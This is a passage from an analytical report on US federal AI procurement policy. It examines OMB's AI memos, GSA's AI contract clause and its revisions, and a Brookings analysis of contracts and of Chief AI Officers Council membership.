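The administration wants to sell American chips, models and software to allies and keep the most advanced technology from adversaries, rather than share advances freely. If the Defense Department keeps its AI secret, that fits well with the second aim, and it doesn't show whether American companies are selling more abroad.

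The plan puts military adoption of AI under innovation, so most defense spending doesn't belong under "Security". The security actions in the third pillar are narrower, and include tracking where advanced chips end up, testing whether frontier models could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. A defense contract would count as security spending if it tested a model for biological risks, but not if it used AI to predict engine failures.

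The Commerce Department leads most of the pillar's actions, so its contracts are a more promising place to look. Their potential value was $197 million, the largest figure the Brookings analysis lists for any civilian agency. Commerce also runs the patent office and the weather service, so some or all of that money may be unrelated to exports or security. Finding out would require reading the contract descriptions.

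Much of the pillar also depends on negotiation and enforcement by government staff, work that never appears in contract data. The verdict that leadership is "unclear" is therefore a fair description of what the contracts can show, but it isn't evidence that the administration is failing at this part of its plan.

### The White House memos on using and buying AI

OMB, the White House budget office, issued two memos on 3 April 2025, over three months before the plan. The AI Action Plan credits OMB with having already removed "onerous rules" from the Biden years. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

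The memo on using AI gave the 24 largest agencies 180 days to publish strategies that identify barriers to their use of AI, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. It also replaced Biden's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with the single category of "high-impact" AI. The Federation of American Scientists warned that some agencies may struggle to develop the same safeguards as others, leaving people unevenly protected.

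OMB's memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) is meant to keep agencies from depending on one vendor. Agencies have to consider early whether they could move their data elsewhere, and their contracts must bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Agencies should also buy American AI where the law allows. The memo doesn't cover common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that suggests the next word.

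The plan's demand for unbiased models became policy through an executive order, which Trump signed the day the plan came out, and then through OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under the first of two principles, "truth-seeking," a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, "ideological neutrality," developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into the model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

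Since 11 December 2025, agencies that want to buy an LLM have had to put these principles into the solicitation. They must ask the vendor for at least its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and how it performed in tests, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. They can ask for more, such as the results of the vendor's own bias tests. If a vendor breaks the rules and refuses to fix the problem, the agency should be able to end the contract.

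Hickok (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The text supports both criticisms, since the required documents come from the vendor or the model's developer, and agencies have to add the principles to old contracts only "to the extent practicable". Agencies are supposed to make that change before they use an option to extend a contract. The memo expires after two years unless OMB renews it.

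These rules may not cover most of the money in the Brookings data. Neither buying memo applies to national security systems, which include weapons and intelligence systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the bias principles to those systems where possible. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value, and an unknown but probably large part of that is for national security systems.

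### GSA's AI contract clause

GSA took three attempts to write these policies into its contracts. It released its first draft of a contract clause on 6 March 2026 and gave companies two weeks to comment, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The agency planned to add the clause to every contract on its Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated deals that many agencies buy from.

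GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the text of that draft, takes its definition of "American AI Systems" from OMB's purchasing memo. Under its terms, the government could have suspended a tool that broke the rules, and a vendor whose model violated the bias principles might have had to pay for the model's removal. MeriTalk reported that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the terms would make AI less safe by requiring systems to answer "regardless of the risks".

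GSA published a softer version in June. It limited what vendors would pay for removing a system and gave them written notice and a chance to fix problems before losing a contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the duties still applied to a model's whole supply chain, including companies with no part in the main contract.

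If a firm sold an agency a document search tool that ran on another company's free model, the June draft would have required the firm to pass the government's terms on to the model's publisher. The publisher might not know about the contract and would never see the agency's documents. Nvidia argued that publishers of open models couldn't meet such terms and that the rule would shut their models out of government work. Palantir worried instead that it would have to answer for models it doesn't control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to issue it and that it contradicted the administration's own priorities. GSA received more than 75 comments, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

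GSA issued the final version in the autumn as a "class deviation", a change to its buying rules that takes effect before the formal rulemaking. It became mandatory on 19 October 2026. The clause applies when the government buys an LLM or a product with an LLM as a material feature, but not when a contractor only uses AI in its own office. The duties now apply only to suppliers that handle government data, so the publisher of the free model in the example would normally be exempt.

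The final clause also drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to build accurate and objective models (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). If the government ends a contract because of the vendor's failures, the vendor's bill for removing the system can't exceed 25% of the order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

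Not every change favored the companies. The June draft allowed the government to suspend a model until the vendor fixed its performance problems, while the final clause allows suspension at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that makes a model materially more biased or less safe. They have 72 hours to report a serious violation, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

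Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the "unbiased AI principles" language with "Hallelujah". She thought the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", although GSA could make only limited changes while the executive order stands. Anex-Ries also called the final text a significant improvement.

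*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that both sides still have worries. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fears that officials could use this vague phrase to reject vendors whose content they dislike. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thinks parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the federal market. In its defense, GSA says it listened to the comments, cut duplicate paperwork and made the terms easier for commercial companies to meet.

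The clause shows a conflict within the innovation pillar. The administration promised to cut red tape for AI companies but also to police the output of models it buys, which requires new rules. By late 2026, a company selling an LLM to the government faced more AI-specific terms than it had before the plan, which is another reason not to read the growth in contracts as a sign of deregulation.

The plan's support for open models has also had mixed results. Contractors don't have to pass the clause's limits on foreign control down to suppliers of "fully open" models, whose developers publish their code and training data. This exception doesn't cover "open-weight" models, whose developers publish only the trained parameters, although the administration promised in the plan to support both. The difference may matter little in practice if the developer never handles government data.

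### The Chief AI Officers Council under Biden and Trump

The plan also gives a larger role to the Chief AI Officers Council, which the Biden administration created in 2024 to coordinate AI policy across agencies. The Trump administration wants agencies to work together on AI adoption mainly through the council. In their June article, Denford and colleagues compared 17 members they identified from the Biden years with nine from the Trump years.

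The Brookings analysis concludes from policy documents that federal AI policy shifted from putting governance first under Biden to putting adoption first under Trump. It finds the same shift in the council members' careers. Under Trump, 89% of members had their previous job in government, compared with 19% under Biden. The analysis interprets this as a change in the council's purpose, from bringing in ideas about AI to putting AI to use.

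The career figures can't support this, because the Brookings analysis classified Biden's council members by the last job they held before joining and Trump's by their current job. Nearly everyone on a council of federal AI officials works for the government, so the 89% figure for Trump's members is unsurprising. If the analysis had classified Biden's members by the jobs they held while on the council, their share would probably have been close to 100% too.

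The groups are also very small. With nine members, 89% is eight people, and one different appointment would change the figure by 11 percentage points. The 19% doesn't correspond to a whole number of people out of 17, but it does match three out of 16, so career information may have been missing for one member.

The contrast the Brookings analysis draws from the policy documents is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on these figures. OMB's April 2025 memos do put more weight on removing barriers to adoption, while keeping safeguards for high-impact uses.

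Denford and colleagues add that federal AI spending "under both administrations" supports their interpretation. But the 2026 batch covers parts of both presidencies, so they would have to split it at January 2025 to compare them.
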